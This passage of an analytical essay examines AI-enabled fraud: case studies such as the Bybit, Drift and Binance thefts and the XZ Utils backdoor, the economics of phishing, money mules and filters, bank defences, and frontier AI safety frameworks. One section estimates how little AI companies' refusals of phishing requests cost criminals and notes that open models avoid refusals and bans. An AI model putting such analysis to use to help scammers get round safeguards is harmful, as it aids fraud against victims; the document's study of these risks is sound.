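Persuading a developer to try a piece of software doesn't sound very difficult, but Ledger Insights notes that the investigators' account of this step is vague, partly because the malicious software was gone. Deceiving Bybit's staff took no persuasion, because they had no reason to doubt their own screens. A false screen probably fools almost everyone, but only a skilled hacker can produce one.

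The trading platform Drift lost $285 million on 1 April 2026 after a much more elaborate deception. According to Drift's account in The Hacker News (2026), people posing as a trading firm approached its contributors at a cryptocurrency conference in autumn 2025. Over six months they met contributors in several countries, discussed trading strategies on Telegram, asked informed questions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift suspects that two contributors then installed malicious software the group had shared. It attributes the theft to North Korean hackers with medium confidence, and says they sent intermediaries of other nationalities to the meetings.

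These people had to understand the business and have professional backgrounds that would survive a check. A chatbot could help with the messages but could not have met people in person at a conference. The deposit shows how much an attacker can spend on credibility when the prize is large. Even if the group lost $1 million every time it failed, one success in 285 attempts would roughly cover the deposits. The theft also took technical work. According to Garcia (2026), Drift announced that the attackers had used a novel method to seize the administrative powers of its Security Council.

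A still larger theft took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance blames North Korea, which denies it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance traces the campaign to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The security team noticed and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned a lot about the engineer and other developers. The campaign also involved fake job interviews, a compromised internal AI tool and an "advanced transaction-authorisation method".

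The alarm calculation assumes that an attack ends when defenders detect a failed attempt. But the break-in detected at Binance in June seems to have given the attackers information they could use later, so being caught once may have improved their chances.

AI was part of the bait and one of the things the attackers compromised, but it is less clear whether it helped them deceive anyone. In *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and for social engineering, but this judgement is about the hackers in general, not this attack.

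### Two years of useful work

The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include, took the longest. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, traces it to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless contribution to the project. Lasse Collin maintained the program as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan did useful programming for over two years, while two other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. One kept pressing after Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems.

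By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the program directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers. The software engineer Andres Freund discovered it about five weeks later, when it had mainly reached test and development versions of Linux.

The XZ Utils backdoor caused no known financial loss. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) points out that nobody saw what the attacker planned to run, which in theory could have been almost anything. The deception succeeded completely, but the attacker failed to keep the backdoor code hidden.

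Jia Tan told few lies. Collin correctly believed that Jia Tan was a capable and helpful programmer, and was wrong only about the motive. Language models had little to do with the deception, since Collin was already calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer" five months before ChatGPT came out.

Today's coding agents could do much of this work, and one attacker might use them to run dozens of helpful identities in different projects. The attacker could then make many attempts at a kind of attack that once took years of a skilled person's time. The attempts wouldn't all be independent, though, because maintainers warn each other. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that soon after the backdoor was discovered, two open-source organisations jointly warned of similar takeover attempts on JavaScript projects.

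### Ordinary impersonation or technical work

These cases can be read as evidence that ordinary impersonation is already enough to cause enormous losses. But preparation, inside knowledge and technical work may have caused most of the damage, with the deception only providing initial access.

| Case | Loss | Time | What the deceivers had to know | Other skills | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | $25.6 million | About a week from payment to discovery | Who could pay, and whom he trusted | Receiving the money | Fake voices and images |
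| Fake executives and lawyers (alleged) | $129 million from all victims | Over a year and a half | Who ran each company and who handled its payments | Laundering | Fake voices and images |
| M&S | £300 million | Two days from entry to detection | One person's details | Network intrusion, ransomware | None reported |
| Bybit | $1.5 billion | Less than a month | Who had access at the supplier, and how Bybit approved transfers | Altering the supplier's software | None reported |
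| Drift | $285 million | Six months | How trading firms work | Malicious software, taking over administrative powers | None reported |
| Binance | $6.3 billion | About five months | Who the developers were | Several kinds of intrusion | Suspected |
| XZ Utils | None known | 29 months | The program's code and its maintainer's situation | Hiding a backdoor | None reported |

Losses from impersonation alone reached about $26 million per victim, and every larger loss also involved hacking. This is probably because an employee can send only what the payment system allows, whereas someone who controls a cryptocurrency wallet can empty it at once. The Arup employee needed 15 transfers to send $25.6 million.

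The M&S case best supports the first reading, since a £300 million loss began with one impersonation. But a reset password does no damage until someone uses it, and a careless intruder might have achieved very little.

Every part of the attack was necessary, so it is more useful to compare how rare the required skills are than to ask which part did the most damage. Without deceiving the developer, the attackers would have needed another way into Safe, and without altering the software, they would have had one developer's laptop and no money. Far fewer people could secretly change the software that protects $1.5 billion than could pose as a recruiter or send a developer a tempting project.

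On that view, better deception by AI would mostly help groups that already have the technical skill, by giving them more ways to gain access. But AI could also supply the technical skill. Surnow notes in *Who Pays?* that the most advanced models can increasingly find and attack software flaws with little human oversight. A group with such a model could cause a very large loss with fairly ordinary deception, and sometimes with none.

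Victims have a reason to emphasise their attackers' skill, because doing so makes the victims look less careless. Drift described a "structured intelligence operation" and Binance a "sophisticated, multi-stage campaign". But according to Gizmodo (2026), some observers blame Drift's team for "incompetence or worse", and Shah (2026), in *The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided*, disputes that the Binance theft was inevitable. Consultants who sell security advice have the opposite bias, since they benefit if people believe better procedures would have prevented the loss.

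### The attempts nobody hears about

All these cases became public because the attackers succeeded, or very nearly did, so they are poor evidence of how often such deceptions work. Suppose criminals try a crude method 10,000 times and an elaborate one 20 times, and each method succeeds five times. A list of the ten successes would make the methods look equally effective, although the crude one works 0.05% of the time and the elaborate one 25%.

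Binance is unusual in publishing a count of failures. It says it stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts in 2026. One success in 58 attempts would be a 1.7% rate, close to the alleged success rate of the fake executives and lawyers. The true rate is probably lower, because exchanges that stopped every attempt have less reason to publish a count. The 58 attempts were also not independent, and some may have been small parts of the same campaign. Still, attackers were able to try dozens of times against a well-defended company that knew it was a target.

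Some successful attacks also stay hidden. Norman told MPs that M&S had received advice that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils would not appear in any list if nobody had found it.

Surveys might fill the gap, but their results are hard to reconcile with complaints to the FBI. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, reports that three-quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, and that a quarter of victims had lost more than $1 million. Yet the business email compromise complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI in 2025 reported only $30 million in total losses, so fewer than 30 of them can have involved losses that large. Either most such victims don't go to the FBI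 or don't mention AI when they do, or many of the suspected deepfakes in the survey were something else.

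## What limits the harm besides deceptive skill

Deceiving someone may be the easy part of a fraud. Criminals also need messages that reach their targets, logins that work and accounts that can receive the money. If any of these is scarce enough, better deception will add little to the harm.

### The shortage of mules

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) made this case about the passwords of American bank customers. Criminals had plenty of passwords. One botnet collected 8,310 bank logins in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The supply later looked even larger. *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?* (Li, Ranieri and colleagues, 2017) counted 12.4 million potential victims of ready-made phishing kits in one year, and 1.9 billion usernames and passwords exposed in data breaches.

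A password lets a thief send money out of an account, but the bank can usually reverse the transfer. Florêncio and Herley infer this from the rule that American banks must refund customers all but at most $50 of electronic transfers they didn't authorise. If a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without trace, banks could not afford these refunds, because any customer could send their savings to a second account they secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. In five thefts from small organisations that they cite, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken.

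Stealing in small amounts doesn't remove the risk of detection. To have an even chance of taking $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10 without anyone noticing, a thief must keep the risk of detection below 0.07% per transfer.

Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Many mules think they have a real job handling payments from home. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief:

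| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The bank can reverse the first transfer but not the second, which the mule authorised in person. So the mule ends up paying, or the bank does if the mule has no money.

Banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money, and most mules handle only one transfer. A thief therefore needs roughly one mule per theft. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. At that ratio, stealing twice as many passwords would gain the criminals nothing.

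*Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by Florêncio and Herley, suggests that this shortage explains why stolen logins were so cheap. One seller wanted $500 for logins to accounts that supposedly held $10 million. But $500 was only the asking price, and the logins may have been cheap because many didn't work.

More thefts require more mules, so this limit tightens as volume grows. Language models could loosen it by writing convincing job offers, since criminals have to deceive the mules too. Criminals may also need fewer mules if they can open accounts under false names. In a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, two companies that sell fraud detection say criminals already use deepfakes and invented identities to pass the identity checks.

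### When victims send the money themselves

Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to stolen passwords. In an investment or romance scam, the victim makes the payment, doing the job that used to require a money mule, so the bank can't treat it as a transfer by a thief.

Cryptocurrency makes this easier still. A victim can buy it from a legitimate exchange and send it to the scammers in a payment that no bank can reverse. The scammers can create unlimited wallets without proving their identity. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. At $9,000 per mule, moving that much through bank accounts would have taken about two million mules a year.

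In Herley's model of scammers' targets, even a completely deceived person counts as a failure if the criminal can't move their money irreversibly. Cryptocurrency made many of these people viable targets. Criminals still have to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but one launderer can do that for many scams.

### Email filters and sender reputation

An email filter checks both the text of a message and the sender's reputation, which is a record of the domain's or server's past activity, including how often people have reported its messages. A new domain that suddenly sends 100,000 emails has no good record, so filters tend to treat its messages as suspicious.

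Language models have made spam filters worse at detecting phishing from an email's text. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which Gmail's filter, Proofpoint and the free program SpamAssassin were substantially less accurate on phishing emails that a model had rephrased. The filter in Braunschweig missed almost every email, but those emails came from a commercial training platform's server, which probably had a better reputation than a criminal's server would. Most of the other phishing trials bypassed the filters, so their click rates overstate what a criminal would get from the same number of emails.

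Large campaigns are also easier to detect. Suppose one recipient in 100 reports a phishing email, and the email provider blocks the campaign after ten reports. On average, about 1,000 people receive it before the block, whether the criminal planned to write to 2,000 people or two million. A criminal who sends everything within minutes may finish before ten people report it, but the sudden burst itself looks suspicious.

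To reach a million people, this criminal needs about 1,000 small campaigns that the provider can't link together. AI can write 1,000 different emails for almost nothing, but each campaign also needs its own domain. Assuming a domain costs $10, this adds one cent per email, the same as Heiding and colleagues' estimate.

A domain cost of one cent per email is enough to make a very crude campaign unprofitable. The Storm botnet's pharmacy emails produced one order of about $100 for every 12.4 million messages, so at that price the domains alone would have cost $124,000 per order. A criminal who gains $100 from each success needs at least one success in 10,000 emails to cover the domain cost. The filter therefore sets a minimum level of skill or targeting, below which sending more emails only loses more money. Criminals can avoid some of this cost by sending from hijacked accounts that already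 have a good reputation.

But email filters can't do much about fraud that starts elsewhere. In authorised fraud, criminals trick the customer into making the payment. According to UK Finance, only 1% of British cases in 2025 began with an email, though these accounted for 7% of the losses. Two-thirds began online, for example on social media or a marketplace, and 17% began by phone or text message. Online platforms can filter fraud too. In one test, sharing the banks' intelligence with a major platform improved its detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%.

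### Logins that a fake page can't steal

Many banks send customers a one-time passcode to confirm a payment or login. Criminals get around this by persuading people to read out the code or type it into a fake page. UK Finance says this is now a common way to misuse British cards.

The codes still seem to reduce how much criminals take each time. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to passcodes and related checks. But criminals responded by attacking more cards. Between 2018 and 2025 the number of cases rose by 44%, while total losses fell by only 11%. When a control lowers the harm per success (h), criminals can make up for some of it with more attempts (N), and AI makes those attempts easier.

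With a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, the user has no code to give away. Their phone or computer holds a secret key that works only with the real website. On a fake page, the device detects that the address is wrong and doesn't use the key, even if the user is completely fooled. Neither a more convincing lure nor a larger number of attempts weakens this protection.

Attackers can still get around this defence by persuading a support desk to reset someone's login, as seems to have happened at M&S, or by persuading the victim to send money. Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what each employee's account can reach, because some people will always click on malicious links.

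### Payee checks

British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if the two don't match. The warning can stop someone who thinks they are paying their solicitor. It doesn't help when the customer intends to pay the scammer, such as for an investment that doesn't exist.

Losses from these two kinds of authorised fraud have moved in opposite directions, as adding up UK Finance's figures shows:

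| Type of authorised fraud | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal redirects a payment meant for someone else | £220m | £139m | −37% |
| Victim intends to pay the scammer | £200m | £437m | +118% |

British losses from frauds in which criminals impersonate a chief executive fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million in 197 cases, even though such frauds should benefit more than most from cloned voices and faces. Better imitation evidently didn't outweigh other changes, which included the name check and greater awareness of these scams among businesses and customers.

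Criminals may have responded to the checks by switching to investment and purchase scams. These scams may also have grown for other reasons, such as more fraudulent advertising on social media.

### Delays, warnings and refunds

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to have doubts and the bank time to investigate. That can matter a great deal, because 43% of scam victims pay within an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026). Once paid, the money is hard to recover. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that British banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund.

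Long scams give banks more chances to intervene. A British romance scam involves 9.7 payments on average. If a bank had an independent 10% chance of stopping each one, it would stop at least one payment in about 64% of scams of that length. In practice, the first payments are often small and look normal, and the victim may ignore a warning because they trust the scammer.

A conversation with a person can work better than a warning on a screen. British bank branches train their staff to call the police when a customer seems to be paying a scammer. In 2025 they made 12,034 calls, which UK Finance says prevented £58.8 million in losses, or roughly £4,900 per call. The total equals about a tenth of that year's authorised fraud losses. But this depends on customers coming into a branch, and staff can't do it for millions of mobile payments.

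Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts, although the refund doesn't take anything back from the criminal. Frontier Economics found that banks added transaction monitoring, payment delays and checks for mules, and that many considered the rule an important reason for doing so.

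The value of authorised fraud in the British instant payment system was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The evaluation had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the banks where it had been highest, which is consistent with the rule having worked, but unusually high rates often fall without any intervention.

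Some of the fraud also moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The PSR, the regulator that introduced the rule and commissioned the evaluation, acknowledges that criminals are adapting.

UK Finance, whose members pay the refunds, says the rule "is not stopping fraud" and reports that authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It disagrees with Frontier Economics partly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. UK Finance's figures for 2025 may therefore include investment scams from 2023, and Frontier Economics can miss recent ones that victims haven't discovered yet.

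In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud losses rose by another 22% and the number of cases by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Old cases are a less convincing explanation for this rise, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually discover when the goods don't arrive.

### Whether banks' detection keeps up with volume

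Banks' detection systems have kept up well with the growth in unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment using stolen details. The table combines what British banks say they stopped with what criminals actually took:

| Year | Attempted | Share stopped | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £1.96 billion | 64% | £709 million |
| 2024 | £2.25 billion | 67% | £744 million |
| 2025 | £2.38 billion | 70% | £703 million |

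Attempted fraud grew by 22% in value over two years, while losses fell slightly. Banks make their own estimates of how much fraud they stopped, and repeated attempts on one card might inflate the total. Still, more attacks give a detection system more examples to learn from, and criminals who reuse devices or accounts make their attacks easier to link.

AI also helps prevent fraud. One payment company told Frontier Economics that it had introduced machine-learning models, clearer warnings and a system for holding risky payments. Its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast, although nobody can check what they would have been without these changes. Some British banks also use software that recognises customers' voices. Fraud through telephone banking fell by 53% in 2025 despite the spread of voice cloning, but this may be partly because fewer people now bank by phone.

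### Refusals and bans by AI companies

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for phishing emails, and they ban users they catch running scams. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that of about 300 phishing emails generated with ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, only 88 were usable. The paper attributes this partly to the models' safeguards, but some emails were rejected for being unrealistic. Even if the safeguards caused every failure, a criminal would need only about 3.4 attempts per usable email. At a few cents per attempt, the safeguards are a small obstacle unless a person has to sort the good emails from the bad.

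Bans work better against larger operations. An AI provider can spot the pattern left by one company running thousands of fake personas, whereas a single scammer who asks for a translation looks like any other customer. A large operation can spread its work over many accounts, but it then has to keep those accounts from looking connected.

Criminals can run open models on their own or rented computers, where no AI company can refuse their requests or close their account. At the speed of the Braunschweig software, one graphics card can generate around 1,900 emails a day. A million personalised emails a day would need about 520 cards, which would cost $25,000 to rent.

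Safeguards on commercial models therefore limit the skill of criminals' attacks more than their number. They may deny criminals any advantage the best models have over open ones, though this benefit shrinks as open models improve. If a commercial model could match the human expert in Braunschweig, who far outdid the small open models, keeping criminals from using it would prevent more than half of the clicks.

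### Police action against scam compounds

Scam compounds need buildings, food and thousands of workers, which makes them hard to hide. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. But compound managers often arrange protection from local authorities, and the researchers cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators.

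A larger scam compound is easier for police to find, so in principle policing limits scams more as they grow. AI reverses this, because if software made contact and built trust, the 40 or so people still needed in a company of 300 could work from an ordinary office or from several countries. Police might then do better to pursue the launderers and senior staff. Britain's specialist payment crime unit disrupted 157 serious and organised criminals in 2025, which it estimates saved £273 million. That estimate depends on how much those criminals would otherwise have stolen and whether others took their place.

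### Do more lures still lead to larger losses?

Losses reported to the FBI rose nearly fivefold between 2020 and 2025, so the amount criminals can cash out isn't fixed. If it were, more or better lures would change who lost money but not the total. Lures didn't necessarily cause the rise, though, because cryptocurrency also made it easier to cash out.

British figures for 2025 separate the two effects a little better. BioCatch, one of the fraud-detection companies that wrote the foreword to the UK Finance report, saw phishing attempts rise by 140% and scam attempts by 62% at nine financial institutions. Yet losses to criminals who broke into online, mobile or telephone banking fell by 27%. This fits Florêncio and Herley's argument that stealing more passwords doesn't bring in more money.

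Losses from authorised fraud did rise, by 19%, but attempts rose by 62%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average attempt brought in about a quarter less than the year before. However, some of the extra attempts may reflect better detection by BioCatch, and some of the losses come from scams that began earlier.

Reported mule activity rose by 16%, much closer to the growth in losses than to the growth in attempts. This could be because a shortage of mules still limits losses, or because mules are easy to find and criminals recruit only as many as they need.

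## Whether scale makes low skill dangerous first

Criminals can make up for poor deception with more attempts, and AI makes attempts cheap. So AI might do serious harm through mediocre scams on a huge scale before it can deceive people as well as an expert can. The argument has five premises:

1. Fraud is already so large that a small proportional increase is serious harm.
2. Crude deception works on some people.
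3. AI makes attempts and follow-up cheap before it reaches expert skill.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of accounts to receive the money, holds the volume down.
5. Defences improve more slowly than the volume grows.

If all five premises are true, an AI doesn't need expert skill to do serious harm. Some are too strong as stated, but weaker versions may still support the conclusion.

### Whether a small increase is serious

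GovAI estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, so a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion. That is far less than the damage OpenAI counts as severe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company prepares for, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybercrime would have to grow by 40% to add even $200 billion.

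A $1 billion loss is still harmful even if the threshold for serious harm is set higher. At $10,000 each, it means 100,000 victims. But the choice of threshold can change whether low-skill AI becomes dangerous first. Low-skill AI might cause $1 billion in losses long before high-skill AI exists, but never cause $200 billion.

### How many attempts it takes to steal $1 billion

It is true that crude deception works on some people, but so does a lure that fools one person in ten billion. Criminals need a success rate that covers their costs. This table shows three ways to take $10,000 from each of 100,000 people:

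| Conversion rate | Attempts needed | Attempts per American adult | Most a criminal can spend per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 1 trillion | 3,700 | 0.1 cents |
| One in 100,000 | 10 billion | 37 | 10 cents |
| One in 1,000 | 100 million | 0.4 | $10 |

All three cases do the same harm, although the best deception is 10,000 times as effective as the worst. The last column is the conversion rate multiplied by $10,000, and a criminal who spends more than that per attempt loses money.

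The next table gives the cost of making that many attempts. It uses one cent per email (the earlier estimate for web domains), 38 cents per call (the approximate cost of the AI caller in the 2024 phone trial), and two cents per text message (an assumption).

| Conversion rate | Email | Text message | AI phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | $10 billion | $20 billion | $380 billion |
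| One in 100,000 | $100 million | $200 million | $3.8 billion |
| One in 1,000 | $1 million | $2 million | $38 million |

The criminals take $1 billion in every case. At one in 1,000, they profit by email, text or phone. At one in 100,000, they profit only by email and text, and at one in 10 million, they lose money on all three.

Sending a trillion emails is technically possible, since the world's spammers sent about that many in eight days in 2008. At the price criminals charged then, a little under $80 per million, it would cost less than $80 million. But modern filters would block most emails from a campaign that didn't keep changing its domains. A trillion is also about 30 times the number of phishing emails Microsoft detects in a year at its 2026 rate. Ten billion would be about a third of that yearly number, and a hundred million is fewer than the Storm botnet sent in a single pharmacy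 campaign.

A trillion texts over a year would mean about ten a day for every American adult, and phone companies and their customers would almost certainly notice. Ten billion would mean about three a month. Most American adults already report at least one suspected scam attempt a day across all channels, so three more a month would not stand out, though the senders would have to keep replacing blocked numbers.

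Phone calls take more time. At one minute each, 100 million calls would keep about 190 lines busy all year, and ten billion would need 19,000. The 38-cent figure comes from calls that people had agreed to take, and an unanswered call costs much less. If unanswered calls were free, ten billion calls would break even when about a quarter were answered and make a profit when fewer were.

Real scams have had conversion rates close to all three. Storm's pharmacy emails were near the lowest rate, livestreams of fake cryptocurrency giveaways were near the middle one, and tweets about such giveaways were near the highest.

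The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that each victim loses $10,000. Storm's shoppers tried to spend about $100 each. If victims lost only $100, ten billion emails with a success rate of one in 100,000 would bring in $10 million and cost $100 million. To be profitable, crude deception therefore needs victims who will hand over a lot of money, or a much higher success rate. It doesn't need many such victims, though, since 100,000 people would be about one in 2,700 American adults.

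### Whether low cost came before skill

The third premise seems to have the order wrong for written lures, because AI could write a good message before it could follow up cheaply. In 2023, GPT-4 could write phishing emails about as well as a communications professional. Insiders at scam compounds later said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI for whole conversations.

But a good opening message is only a small part of an expert's skill. At the German university, AI was cheap before it could match an expert. It wrote each personalised email for a few cents but got fewer than half as many clicks as the human specialist. The company behind the fake dating apps had also found a model cheap enough for chat on a large scale, and its scheme needed only small payments.

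Scale makes low deceptive skill dangerous before high skill in personalised emails and small-payment chat scams, but there is less evidence that it does so in large investment frauds, where senior staff still handled the money. The order also matters less if AI becomes expert at deception soon after it becomes cheap. If the gap is only a year, criminals may barely have time to build large low-skill operations before they can replace them with better ones.

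### Limits that slow fraud without stopping it

The fourth premise is false as stated. Criminals with stolen passwords have long lacked enough accounts to receive the money, and filters make the crudest email campaigns unprofitable.

However, these limits would have to be almost perfect to keep the added harm small. GovAI puts individuals' direct losses at about $200 billion a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts against individuals, the new attempts were as effective as the old ones, and other limits prevented 99% of the extra losses, the remaining 1% would be $2 billion a year. A shortage of money mules could prevent even that, but not when victims pay in cryptocurrency.

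British banks provide the best evidence against the last premise, that defences improve too slowly. They stopped a growing share of unauthorised fraud between 2023 and 2025, so losses hardly changed even though the value of attempted fraud rose by 22%.

A much larger increase in attempts would be harder to absorb. If A is the value of attempted fraud and s is the share that banks stop, then:

Losses = A × (1 − s)

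British banks stopped 70% of attempted fraud in 2025 and let 30% through. If attempts double, a bank with that record can let only 15% through to keep losses level, so it must stop 85%. If attempts rise tenfold, it must stop 97%. British banks have done less well against authorised fraud, where losses are still rising.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Two published models estimate how much AI adds to the volume and success of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, covers nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. It uses four factors for each kind: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Multiplying the first two gives the volume,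 N.

In the low-skill phishing scenario, one amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend phishes someone at a small company or regional bank, gets into their inbox and changes the payment details on a real invoice. In one past case, a California couple redirected $2.8 million by altering a health insurance invoice.

For each scenario, the researchers estimated the losses without useful AI, then how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular hacking problems from two standard tests. With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the phishing scenario had the largest proportional increase. The researchers' reasons were that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets.

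No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the increase. For example, if the number of attackers rises by 50% and the success rate by 20%, losses rise by 80%. The number of attackers accounts for ln(1.5) ÷ ln(1.8), or 69%, of that increase, and the success rate accounts for the other 31%.

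The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change. More attempts attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. This is evidence against the simplest version of the scale argument, in which each scammer sends far more messages. But volume also grows when more people become scammers, and the phishing scenario had one of the two largest increases in total attempts.

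These results are weak evidence because the phishing estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, playing five imaginary experts. One real expert checked the answers for implausible values. The two tests also measure hacking and include no social engineering.

Nine human experts also made estimates for one ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If the simulated experts also underestimated quantities for phishing, the model understates the effect of volume relative to that of success rates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

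### An estimate of $15 billion

The second model comes from the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues. They divide GovAI's $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate what an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if anyone could use it online.

Before AI, business email compromise and other social engineering consist of two million attempts a year. Of these, 17% succeed and cost $250,000 each, for a total of $85 billion. AI adds 15% more attempts, and 20% of the new ones succeed:

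2 million × 0.15 × 0.20 × $250,000 = $15 billion

The same method gives $19.2 billion for phishing that steals passwords and $67.9 billion for all ten kinds of attack. About 73% of that total comes from less skilled attackers, but the researchers chose the inputs themselves, adjusted them to add up to $500 billion, and call the large share of low-skill attacks "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

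The $15 billion changes a lot when one input changes:

| Change to the social engineering estimate | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|
| None | $15 billion |
| AI adds 1% more attempts instead of 15% | $1 billion |
| AI adds 30% more attempts | $30 billion |
| New attempts succeed no more often than old ones (17%) | $12.75 billion |
| 1% of new attempts succeed | $0.75 billion |
| Each success costs $123,000, the FBI's average for business email compromise | $7.4 billion |
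| Worldwide cybercrime costs $100 billion, not $500 billion | $3 billion |
| AI raises the success rate of old attempts to 20% as well | $30 billion |

The 1% success rate is close to the one in the alleged scheme with fake executives and lawyers. A rate of 17% or 20% seems very high if an attempt means one email. Microsoft counted 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise in three months, or about 43 million a year at that pace. If those attempts produced all 340,000 successes in the pre-AI estimate, the success rate would be about 0.8%. The two million "attempts" may therefore be frauds that had already got past the first message.

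The last row of the table matters most for the argument about scale. In the published calculation, better deception improves only the new attempts, so it accounts for $2.25 billion of the $15 billion. But existing scammers can use AI too. If it raises their success rate from 17% to 20%, that alone adds $15 billion, compared with $12.75 billion from 15% more attempts at the old rate. A small increase in skill can therefore do as much harm as a 15% increase in attempts, if every scammer benefits from it.

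Both models leave out better defences, but for different reasons. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues think defenders' AI is most advanced against these common attacks, though they call this a judgement rather than a measurement. If defenders prevented half the added harm from less skilled attackers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

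### What AI companies and regulators watch for

OpenAI's first version of its framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the highest persuasion threshold, which described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a harmful belief. A scam that convinces one person in 100,000 requires far less skill than that.

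OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, saying the risk didn't meet its new criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead handle persuasion through measures including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. thezvi agrees that society has to respond too, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI.

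OpenAI now tracks a risk only if there is a plausible route to the harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass fraud has a plausible route, and researchers can measure parts of it. Fraud is old, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if criminals could not previously achieve it at that scale or cost, so very cheap automated fraud might qualify.

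The other two criteria are harder for fraud to meet. Severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and fraud losses build up over months, which gives banks and police time to respond. For hacking, however, OpenAI lists an increase in the volume of existing cyberattacks as one of the dangers.

Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for hacking, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the same four risks. Mass fraud fits the code's entry on manipulation, which includes deception aimed at large populations, better than its entry on "sophisticated" cyberattacks.

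Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The framework's threshold applies to models with powerful manipulative abilities that could lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on the volume of manipulation, but because the threshold also requires powerful abilities, a cheap model with weak ones might not meet it, however much fraud it made possible.

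Changes in 2026 have mostly concerned hacking. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The earlier version they compare it with described the danger but did not set a threshold either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company could not rule out its highest level of hacking ability in a model called Astra.

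### Whether a capability test can catch harm from volume

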